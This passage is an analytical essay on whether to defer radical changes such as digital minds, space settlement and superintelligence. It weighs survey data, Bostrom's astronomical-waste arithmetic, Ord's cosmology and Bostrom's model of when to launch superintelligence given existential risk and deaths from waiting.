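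These risks are a poor reason to postpone a cure for malaria, but they could justify attaching conditions to it, such as licensing the drug to many manufacturers so that no single company controls the supply. Similarly, a government could automate its paperwork but keep human soldiers, or require schools to offer AI tutors from several developers. The strategy then has to regulate how people get the familiar gains as well as which gains they pursue.

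### What people say they endorse

Some surveys have asked about radical changes directly. For *Living to 120 and Beyond*, the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults in March and April 2013 to imagine treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. 38% said they would want the treatments and 56% said they would not, although 68% thought most other people would want them. More respondents expected the treatments to be bad for society (51%) than good (41%).

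On these figures, much longer life is not a familiar outcome, at least in the United States. But many of those who said no would presumably accept a cure for their own cancer, then one for heart disease, and later one for dementia. Each cure would be a familiar gain, and together they might take a person a good part of the way to 120. People may therefore accept, one cure at a time, a longer life that they would reject if it were offered all at once.

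The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, asked American adults in its 2021 AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) survey whether they would support a worldwide ban on developing sentient robots or AI systems. About 58% said they would, while a group of forecasters had predicted 25%.

Support seems to have grown since then. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report 62% support in 2023 and 66% in November and December 2024, when they surveyed 1,099 adults chosen to represent the American population. They put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for research, and only 57% supported the ban. The Prolific group was more liberal and knew more about AI, but such differences explained little of the gap in most attitudes. The nine-point gap is far too large to be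 chance, so how people are recruited can affect the results as much as several years of changing opinion.

According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71% of respondents in 2023 also supported a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, 72% supported one on robot-human hybrids, and 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers. The paper puts support for the ban on sentient AI at 70% rather than 62%, possibly because there were two rounds of the survey that year.

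In the 2023 research, 63% of respondents supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Because that figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban, it does not show how many support deferral.

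These surveys are fairly good evidence that most Americans do not currently endorse digital minds, mind uploading or superintelligence, but much weaker evidence of what people would think if they knew what these changes involved. In 2021 only 35% of AIMS respondents said that AI could ever be sentient, so many supporters of the ban must have doubted that sentient AI was possible. In the representative 2024 sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed. The reported support also includes people who only "somewhat" agree and excludes those with no opinion.

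The survey questions didn't mention the drawbacks of a ban on superintelligence. Someone who supports a ban might feel differently if it meant waiting another twenty years for a Parkinson's treatment. A more useful survey would describe the likely gains and losses and give people time to discuss them before asking again. It would also need to include people outside the United States, since a global ban would apply to everyone. Digital people who don't yet exist can't be surveyed about whether they would want to exist.

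### Proposals to postpone particular changes

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness (which he calls "synthetic phenomenology") or knowingly risks doing so. He fears an "explosion" of suffering, in which a few million researchers and officials cause misery for far more conscious machines. Evolution has already filled the world with animals that suffer, and he thinks people should not risk repeating this in computers.

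Metzinger's argument does not require such an explosion to be likely. Nobody can calculate the risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no account of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals. He thinks it is unethical to run an incalculable risk when the harm could be vast and irreversible. He also gives more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Anyone who weighs the two equally has less reason to accept the ban, since conscious machines might have wonderful lives.

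Metzinger's proposal is a true deferral because it includes a way to end the ban. He wants governments to fund research on artificial suffering and revise the rules as they learn more, which could mean lifting the ban before 2050 or extending it. He starts by listing conditions that he thinks any being must meet to suffer. For instance, it must be conscious, and it must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. If engineers could reliably prevent any one of these conditions, they could build machines that do not suffer. He admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might create it for the first time.

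*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error common in discussions of AI. The words "knowingly risks" also pose a practical difficulty. If Long and colleagues are right that ordinary AI development might soon produce conscious systems, a broad reading of the ban could cover the large AI systems that researchers would use to look for cures. A narrow reading would let a company continue as long as it claimed not to know. Long and colleagues ask only that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

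A partial limit already exists for space. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty over any part of outer space, including the Moon, by occupation or any other means. The treaty binds 118 states, but Barentine (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, argues that its institutions no longer work as intended.

It is also unclear how much the treaty prevents. O'Brien explains in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?* that the signatories of the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for space exploration, hold that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. The United States, Japan and Luxembourg have passed laws that let their citizens own what they extract. On this reading, a company may own the ice it digs out of the Moon even though no country may own the Moon itself. The distinction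 between extracting resources and claiming territory is clear when a few robots are mining, but it would be much less clear if self-copying machines could take an asteroid apart.

Forethought's *Better Futures* essays list space governance and "explicitly temporary commitments" as ways to keep options open. One such commitment might be a treaty on mining rights that expires after thirty years, so that a hurried bargain would not be permanent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) cautions that its proposals are only potential actions that nobody has vetted deeply. In 2026, MacAskill suggested a more specific limit of no settlement outside the solar system before 2100.

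Such agreements may be easiest to reach while no country can act alone, which may not last. In a podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service, and whether the country could use this lead to shut rivals out of space. In *Space governance*, 80,000 Hours doubts that enough countries and companies would agree to a serious delay. It suggests settling in advance how to allocate property and resolve disputes. That would make a later rush for resources less dangerous, but it would also mean deciding now some questions that deferral would leave open.

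In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. A public statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 was closer to deferral. It called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

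A ban on superintelligence would postpone much more than a ban on digital minds or star settlement would, because it would also delay any familiar gains that depend on superintelligence.

### An AI limited to set tasks

Developers could build systems that only attempt limited jobs, instead of restricting what people may do with AI. Arbital's reference article *Task-directed AGI* describes this idea, which Yudkowsky has helped to develop. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level.) A task-directed AGI follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. If someone asks it to paint a car pink, it paints one car and stops. Bostrom calls the alternative a "sovereign", a system that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement.

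The article gives several reasons to think that a task-directed system would be easier to make safe. It can ask its users questions before and during a job. Its builders can limit its abilities to what the job requires, and each job ends. Explaining to an AI system what "cure cancer" means, including that it must not kill the patients, is also easier than explaining everything that people value. Even so, the article says only that the problem might go from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Each new order would also tempt the people giving it to abuse their power.

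Limiting an AI system to set tasks seems to fit the two-step strategy well, since the tasks could be familiar gains and people would keep the larger decisions for themselves. But Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, argues that each small increase in the first AGI's power makes it more dangerous, so its builders should use it only for the least dangerous plan that stops the next AGIs from destroying the world. He means the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI system, which may not be the one that looks safest to an observer. On this view, even a cure for cancer should wait unless it is part of that plan.

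Soares (2022) writes in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* that a competent international collaboration would ideally manage the arrival of AGI, but he does not expect one. He argues that a small group may therefore have to use AGI to end the period of acute danger, but that it must not then impose its own values. Once the danger has passed, he thinks the group should hand the larger questions to a process that allows for moral growth, and that nobody should make lasting decisions in a hurry. He would prefer a short reflection to a long one if it were enough.

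One problem with the plan is that it would use the least reversible item in the table to keep the others reversible. To end the acute danger, the group would have to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, which would take powers much like those of a world police. Soares answers that a group able to align an AGI would probably also have the good sense to give up control. That is a lot of trust to place in a group that nobody chose. A commenter on his essay also objects that no handover process is neutral, because choosing how people's values may develop already favours some values over others. This seems right, although a process that people can later revise locks in much less than a finished plan would.

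Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a far wider use of AI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He describes cures for most diseases, better mental health and rapid growth in poor countries. He deliberately leaves out topics such as uploaded minds and space exploration because they make the subject sound like science fiction. The benefits he describes are mostly familiar. The main exception is a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years, which most of Pew's respondents would presumably not have wanted.

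Amodei's essay describes what people could gain from AI, but it does not propose stopping at those gains. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and he wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain a clear military advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares would have the first AGI do as little as possible. The two-step strategy is meant to secure most of the benefits Amodei describes, while keeping the AI systems that produce them under limits closer to Yudkowsky's.

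That combination may not be available. In the discussion below the Arbital article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a system needing human input for every medium-term or long-term decision would operate at "an incredible disadvantage". He would let the system predict what its users would say and consult them only occasionally. Yudkowsky replies that predicting people well enough is probably much harder than carrying out a modest order with few side effects. If Christiano is right, developers who accept the limits may fall behind those who don't.

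### Can people have the cures without the rest?

An AI system powerful enough to deliver the familiar gains may already be powerful enough to force radical change. Bostrom and colleagues expect superintelligence to make outward and inward growth possible at about the same time. Outward growth means settling other star systems with spacecraft that copy themselves, and inward growth means better health, longer lives and richer experience. AI scientists that could defeat ageing could probably design the spacecraft too, and whoever controlled those AI scientists could decide to have the spacecraft built.

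The AI workforce might itself also be a radical change. If the AI scientists were conscious, a company that ran ten million of them to cure Alzheimer's disease would have created ten million digital minds. Society would then have to face the question of digital minds that it had meant to postpone, because the cure would depend on the answer.

The objection is strongest for the hardest problems, such as reversing ageing or regrowing a damaged brain, which may need something much closer to superintelligence than specialised AI. Specialised AI might be enough for a malaria vaccine. Clarke and Whittlestone describe how AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made a breakthrough on a problem that had held biologists up for years. It predicts these shapes without planning, running a company or setting its own goals. Ending extreme poverty depends at least as much on money and government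 as on new science.

A cautious version of the strategy could start with the familiar gains that require the least powerful AI and work up to those that require the most. People with diseases that only the most powerful systems could cure would lose most from this, and some of them would die before they could be treated.

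## How much does delay cost if all future lives count?

On the impersonal view, postponing the settlement of space is a loss because the people who would have lived there in the meantime never exist. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay prevents an enormous number of lives, yet he concluded that anyone who takes this estimate seriously should care much more about safety than about speed.

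### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom's calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he takes to contain about 10¹³ stars. He cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer could draw enough power from one star to perform 10⁴² operations per second. (Building it would require advanced molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has.) A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer. If a computer can support a mind by doing as much processing as a brain does, the number of minds that the supercluster could support at any one time is

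10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each of those people lives for about a century, settling the supercluster a century late means that 10³⁸ fewer people ever live. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay prevents roughly 10²⁹ lives.

Many people doubt that a simulated brain would be conscious, so Bostrom repeats the calculation for biological humans. He supposes that ten billion of them could live around an average star, which gives 10²³ people at a time and more than 10¹³ lives lost for each second of delay. That is over a thousand times the Earth's present population. He also mentions a much higher estimate, of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but sets it aside because it assumes that people could use all the wasted energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

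Bostrom advises utilitarians to "minimize existential risk" rather than focus on speeding up technology, even if settling space one second sooner would create ten trillion happy lives. An existential catastrophe could prevent settlement altogether, losing every life the supercluster could have supported over the billions of years its galaxies will last. The delays that people could realistically cause or prevent last only years or decades. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

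According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste*, people often use the phrase to mean the loss that extinction would cause. Bostrom's term covers only the loss from delay, which by his own argument is much smaller.

### Why the share matters more than the number

Bostrom does not explain how he reached the figure of 10 million years, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the supercluster could support 10³⁸ lives per century for a billion years, or 10 million centuries, it would support 10⁴⁵ lives in total. A delay of 10 million years removes 100,000 of those centuries and so prevents 10⁴³ lives, which is 1% of the total. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point saves 1% of the total on average, so it would offset the delay. If the galaxies last for several billion years, the break-even delay is several times longer.

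The calculation gives the same answer with biological humans. The total falls to 10³⁰ lives, the delay prevents 10²⁸ of them, and the reduction in risk saves 10²⁸. The number of people per star affects the loss and the gain equally, so it cancels out. A reader who finds 10²⁹ lives per second absurd can use any other number without changing how long a wait is worthwhile.

What does matter is the share of the future's value that each year of delay removes. Call this share s. Suppose that humanity has a probability P of avoiding existential catastrophe if it goes ahead now, and that waiting T years would raise the probability to P + Δ. Waiting is better if

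(P + Δ)(1 − sT) > P.

If success after the wait is nearly certain, the delay T is acceptable only if it is less than about Δ/s. If the chance of success is only about a half, the acceptable delay roughly doubles, because delay reduces the value of the future only if humanity survives, whereas each extra percentage point of safety is worth the same whatever the starting chance.

### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

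Cosmology gives a better estimate of s than Bostrom's rough appeal to the lifespan of galaxies. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a light signal that leaves Earth today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. For a signal that leaves next year, the limit will be about one light year shorter.

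The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so when the radius shrinks by a tiny fraction, the volume shrinks by three times that fraction. The yearly loss is therefore 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in five billion. He calculates that the sphere contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion because the counts are uncertain. On average, about three galaxies pass out of reach each year.

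If s is one part in five billion, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 0.01 × 5 billion, or 50 million, years. The table gives Ord's figures for delays of a million years or more. The figures for the two shorter delays use the same rate.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |
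| 10 million years | 1 in 500 |
| 100 million years | 1 in 50 |
| 1 billion years | about 1 in 5 |
| 10 billion years | about 4 in 5 |

The ten-thousand-year reflection that MacAskill once imagined would put two-millionths of the reachable galaxies out of reach. It would make up for that loss if it raised the chance of success by 0.0002 percentage points, or if it improved what people did with each galaxy by two parts in a million. A million-year reflection would need gains only a hundred times as large. The losses become large only after hundreds of millions of years. After about 150 billion years, nobody could leave the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, including our own, that gravity holds together.

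Paul Christiano reached a similar figure in 2013 with almost no astronomy. The universe is roughly 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if natural processes were now destroying much more than one part in 10 billion of its value each year. In the EA Forum entry's summary of the argument, the expansion of space and the burning of stars both seem slow enough to fit this estimate, which makes one percentage point worth about 100 million years of delay. This is a rule of thumb, and Ord's yearly loss is about twice as high, but it is reassuring that such different methods roughly agree. The entry also compares the losses over a decade. Delay loses about a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe loses a thousandth in expectation, which is a million times more.

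Bostrom may overstate the waste when he describes suns shining on empty rooms. According to Ord, stars will release less than 0.1% of their mass as light. A civilisation could convert 5.7% of its matter's mass into light by dropping it into black holes, so the starlight lost before the civilisation arrived would hardly matter.

Some of the lives Bostrom counts as lost might also only be postponed. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit of information is proportional to the computer's temperature, and the universe is cooling. In about 500 billion years, the background temperature will be a trillionth of what it is now, so the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation. A civilisation of digital minds might do best to save its fuel until then. Ord treats the trillionfold gain as an upper limit, since nobody knows whether computers could work at such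 temperatures, and other researchers have questioned the strategy. Saving fuel also works only in galaxies that people have already reached, so it would not recover the three galaxies lost each year.

### Leaving later and travelling faster

How far people get depends much more on how fast they travel than on when they set out. A spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light gets only a tenth as far as light does, and so reaches a thousandth as much matter, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of distance. By the same rule, a probe that is 0.1% faster reaches about 0.3% more galaxies. That improvement alone would justify waiting up to 15 million years.

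Slowing down is the hard part of a fast journey. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a 30-gram machine that could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself, and calculates how much fuel it would need to slow down. A probe using nuclear fusion would need a mass of about 14 tonnes to brake from 80% of light speed, and more than a billion tonnes to brake from 99%. With antimatter, a 3.2-kilogram probe could brake from 99%. The paper settles on one practical speed for each type of engine, and the last column below applies the cube rule to those speeds.

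| Braking engine | Speed, as a share of light speed | Share of reachable galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 13% |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 51% |
| Antimatter | 99% | 97% |

These shares are somewhat optimistic, because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe, and it would have to stop and speed up again along the way. On these figures, though, a civilisation that waited 100 million years for fusion engines would lose 2% of the galaxies through the delay but still reach about four times as many as it could have with fission.

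Later ships would also overtake earlier ones, at least on long journeys. Suppose one probe leaves at 50% of light speed and another leaves a million years later at 80%. The second catches the first after about 1.3 million light years, well beyond the Milky Way but only about halfway to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Early probes would therefore face no competition from later ones within our galaxy, but the later ones would reach nearly everything beyond it first. MacAskill's worry that the first departures could determine who controls what is strongest for nearby stars, or if the first ships already travel close to the maximum speed.

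Some early expansion might increase how far people eventually get, even if nobody should hurry to send probes to distant galaxies. People who settled a few thousand nearby stars would have far more energy, materials and researchers to design better engines than if they had stayed at home to do research.

### What happens if the assumptions fail?

The break-even figure of 50 million years depends on several assumptions, and they do not all fail in the same direction.

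Bostrom assumes that value is proportional to resources, so that twice as many settled galaxies are twice as good. If value instead grows with the square root of the number of galaxies, losing 1% of them loses only about 0.5% of the value, and reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 100 million years. If one galaxy were enough for nearly everything worth having, losing the distant ones would lose almost none of the value. People who reject Bostrom's way of adding up lives therefore have even less reason to hurry into space, although they may still regret the good years that humanity misses closer to home. Bostrom also assumes that the extra lives would be worth living, and if they would be miserable, delay is a benefit.

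Discounting changes the answer far more. Economists often give less weight to later benefits. If someone discounts wellbeing itself by 1% a year, each year of delay makes the whole settled future worth 1% less, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year instead of 50 million. At a discount rate of 0.1%, it justifies about ten years.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord rejects this kind of discounting, as most moral philosophers do. He cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to whether a benefit to others came sooner or later. He accepts that humanity may not survive to enjoy a distant benefit, but would account for this by estimating the chance of survival directly. By contrast, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek argue that moral concern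 for future wellbeing should decline with time, for reasons including equality and the special duties people owe one another.

Special duties are a good reason to care more about one's own children than about strangers a million years from now. But a constant yearly discount rate is hard to defend over such long periods. At 1% a year, one life today outweighs more than 10⁴³ lives ten thousand years from now. A person who cares less about the distant future could avoid this result by letting the rate fall towards zero, but then patience about space would again look sensible.

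Rivals could increase the loss from delay. Suppose other civilisations surround us at a distance of a billion light years, begin expanding when we could have begun, and also travel at 80% of light speed. If we left at once, we would meet them halfway. If we left a million years late, we would meet them 400,000 light years closer to home and lose about 0.24% of our territory (ignoring the expansion of space). That is twelve times the loss without rivals, but reducing risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of about four million years.

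We might not see such rivals in time to react. Ord calculates that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would become visible from Earth only once it had come halfway here. On the impersonal view, though, losing territory to them is bad only if they would use it worse than we would. Competition between groups on Earth is a more serious problem, because a group that waits could lose everything to one that doesn't.

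The calculation also assumes that waiting is safe. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year would reduce the expected value of the future 5,000 times as much as the receding galaxies do. On the impersonal view, danger could easily account for most of the expected loss from waiting.

The astronomy is the most secure part of the argument, but it could also be wrong. Ord relies on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Measurements of the relevant quantity are within about 10% of the model's prediction. If the expansion eventually stopped accelerating, the limit on how far people could travel would disappear, and we would lose less by delaying. If dark energy grew stronger, galaxies might become unreachable sooner.

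### Would the end come later too?

A century's delay shortens the settled part of humanity's history by a century only if humanity ends at a fixed time. If the end also came a century later, that part would be just as long. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord examines this difference by asking what would happen if all progress, from science to moral norms, were a year further ahead.

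If something outside human control ends humanity, such as an asteroid or the death of the sun, making progress happen a year earlier is good. People skip a year at today's standard of life and gain one at the much higher standard of the final period. But if progress itself leads to the end, for instance through a technology that always destroys its inventors, the end also comes a year earlier, and people lose a year at today's standard without gaining one later. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. He does not claim to know which kind of end is more likely, and he says he isn't arguing against progress.

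Let v₀ be the value of a year now and v₁ the value of a year at the end of humanity's future. Ord shows that moving all progress forward by a short time t adds about (v₁ − v₀)t in value if the end is fixed, and subtracts about v₀t if the end moves with progress. A delay reverses the signs. Neither formula depends on the length of humanity's future, so a given delay can affect only a smaller share of a longer future.

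Deferral differs from the uniform delay that Ord models because people would have the familiar gains while they waited. Suppose a year is worth 3 units in a world that has cured its diseases and ended poverty, and 100 units in a world that has gone on to radical change. If radical change began now, the second world would last a billion years, for a total of 100 billion units, but people put it off for fifty years. If an outside event fixes the date when the world ends, they get fifty years at 3 units instead of 100 and lose 4,850 units. If the end instead comes a billion years after radical change begins, the second world still gets its full billion years, and people gain fifty extra years at 3 units, or 150 units.

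However, the galaxies keep receding even if humanity's end is postponed. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies, fifty years of delay loses one part in 100 million of the total, or 1,000 units, which turns the gain of 150 into a loss of 850. So on the impersonal view deferral usually loses some value, even when it postpones the end. In this example the loss is a tiny share of the total either way. It is largest when the end is fixed, because it then includes both the 4,850 units and the 1,000. That combined loss of 5,850 units is about one part in 17 million of the total, and deferral would make up for it by reducing existential risk by that amount.

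Deferral could also increase the risk of catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up every kind of technology usually lowers the total risk, even if it raises the risk in the short run. Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. They allow for exceptions, such as extreme policy failures or cases where the acceleration itself is dangerous. Ord similarly concedes that if moving ahead by a year lets humanity skip that year's risk, it could be good even if all later risks arrive sooner.

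If this is right, slowing all technology would do much more harm through added risk than through lost galaxies. But deferral would slow only some technologies, while others, including medicine and perhaps defences against pandemics, continued to improve. A result about speeding up all technology therefore does not show whether deferral would make people safer.

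## How much does delay cost people who are alive now?

For people alive now, the main harm from delay is the deaths that better medicine could have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from disease and ageing. In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom asks how large a risk of catastrophe would be worth taking to prevent those deaths, and how long people should wait for the risk to fall.

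He deliberately considers only people who already exist, leaving out future generations as well as digital minds and other topics he calls "arcane". To keep the mathematics simple, he also assumes that people launch superintelligence on a single date, after which it either kills everyone or succeeds.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with severe coronary disease might die on the operating table, but without the operation a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps adding up. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because people can stay safe by refusing to play roulette but not by refusing superintelligence.

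The average person alive today can expect to live about another 40 years. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average, even without mind uploading. If launching superintelligence has probability x of killing everyone, people's remaining life expectancy after a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

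The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the chance afterwards, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. A person with a constant yearly chance m of dying lives for 1/m years on average. Never launching is therefore worth q₀/m₀, and launching now is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

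x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The table gives the highest risk worth taking on this formula.

| Remaining years after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% figure depends almost entirely on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Some people, including many of the Americans who told Pew they would refuse treatments to live to 120, may not want the extra years. For them the only gain would be a better life, and a life of the same length but twice as good would justify a risk of up to 50%.

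Bostrom's figure is also an average. In the forum discussion of his paper, one reader asked why everyone should expect to receive the treatments. If only 1% of people did, average remaining life after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 25%. Even a 25% risk would be far too high for the other 99%, who would share the danger and gain nothing.

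Other readers pointed out that AI could do worse than kill people, for instance by leaving them in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as success would be good, the highest acceptable risk would be about 49%. But Bostrom notes that an AI system with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people could accept a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

### How long to wait for safer AI

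People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose that a launch today would have a probability p₀ of killing everyone, and that safety research lowers this risk by a fixed fraction g each year. Bostrom sets r = −ln(1 − g) and finds that the best time to launch, in years from now, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the result is zero or negative, people should launch at once.

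For example, suppose the risk of dying in a launch is 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. Waiting for the first year lowers the risk by five percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in a launch anyway, so only about 1.25% of people die because of the wait. Waiting is therefore clearly worth it. After 9.4 years, the risk is down to about 19%. Another year would then lower it by 1.9 points, but about 2% of people would die because of the wait, so people should stop waiting.

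| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who reran the model found the misprint.)

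A short wait makes sense if safety progress is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work, or very slow, because people die while the risk hardly changes. Waiting for decades makes sense only if the danger is very high and progress is slow but still useful.

Bostrom simplifies by giving everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but overstates how many people would die during a short wait. If 170,000 of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each day, the real figure is about 0.76% a year. If we use that rate during the wait and keep his other assumptions, the best wait for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year is about eleven years instead of eight months. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait is somewhat shorter than eleven years, but it would still be years.

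### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements, one on top of another. The table shows how each changes the best wait.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | At once |
| With a 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | At once | 6.7 years | At once |
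| And extra years worth less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The discount represents people who care less about later years of their lives. With a discount of 3% a year, 1,400 more years are worth only about 1.8 times as much as 40, so they have much less reason to gamble for the extra years. If safety research made no progress, people with this discount rate would still launch at a 20% risk, but never at 50%.

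If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, people lose more by waiting, so the best launch date becomes earlier again. Once the future is attractive enough, however, present life hardly counts in comparison, and the main aim is to be alive when superintelligence succeeds. Making the future a thousand times better instead of ten times better would then change the best date little. If the improvement is large, discounting can even favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life soon.

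The last refinement allows for caution. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even though their expected lifespan would be unchanged. Bostrom therefore supposes that an extra decade matters more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. He measures this with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, a typical value from health economics.

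The cautious people in this version still take large risks. If the risk starts at 50% or more and falls by a tenth each year, they launch when it is about 21%. If research halves it every year, they wait until it is about 4%. Their caution is also rather mild. With the same discount rate and coefficient, someone expecting to live 40 more years would accept roughly a 17% chance of dying today to raise that to 80 years, a gamble many people would probably refuse.

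### Why hurry and then pause?

So far, safety research has progressed at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once developers had a system ready to deploy, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow again after they had solved the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, developers already have such a system. The risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years, and 2% after that. An initial risk of 20% would fall to about 14% after 0.3 years and about 10% after 1.3 years. Five more years would lower it only to about 8%, and about 12% of the people waiting would die in that time. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years. It is the same if the initial risk is 50%, but only 0.3 years if the risk is 5%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

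This is why Bostrom often finds it best to reach the capability quickly and pause afterwards. Suppose that developers would normally need five years to build the system, that safety research would lower the risk by 5% a year during that time, and that people could skip those years. If the initial risk were 20%, they should skip them and then pause for 1.3 years, because a year with the finished system would lower the risk more than a year without it. If the initial risk were 80%, they should take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2.

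Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on rates of progress that he chose for illustration. It also depends on someone being able to pause at the crucial moment, and he lists many ways a pause could fail or do harm. If developers hurried and then could not stop, they would have given up years of safety research for nothing.

Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than any launch date fixed in advance. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. Its initial risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, with equal probability. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and its chance of failing equals the risk at that moment. These tests can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

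In the scenario where developers already have the system, following the tests lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress between the second and seventh years is twice as fast, testing instead shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People do better in both cases because the launch comes sooner after good results and later after bad ones. But the tests are useful only if those in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

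### The old, the ill and the young

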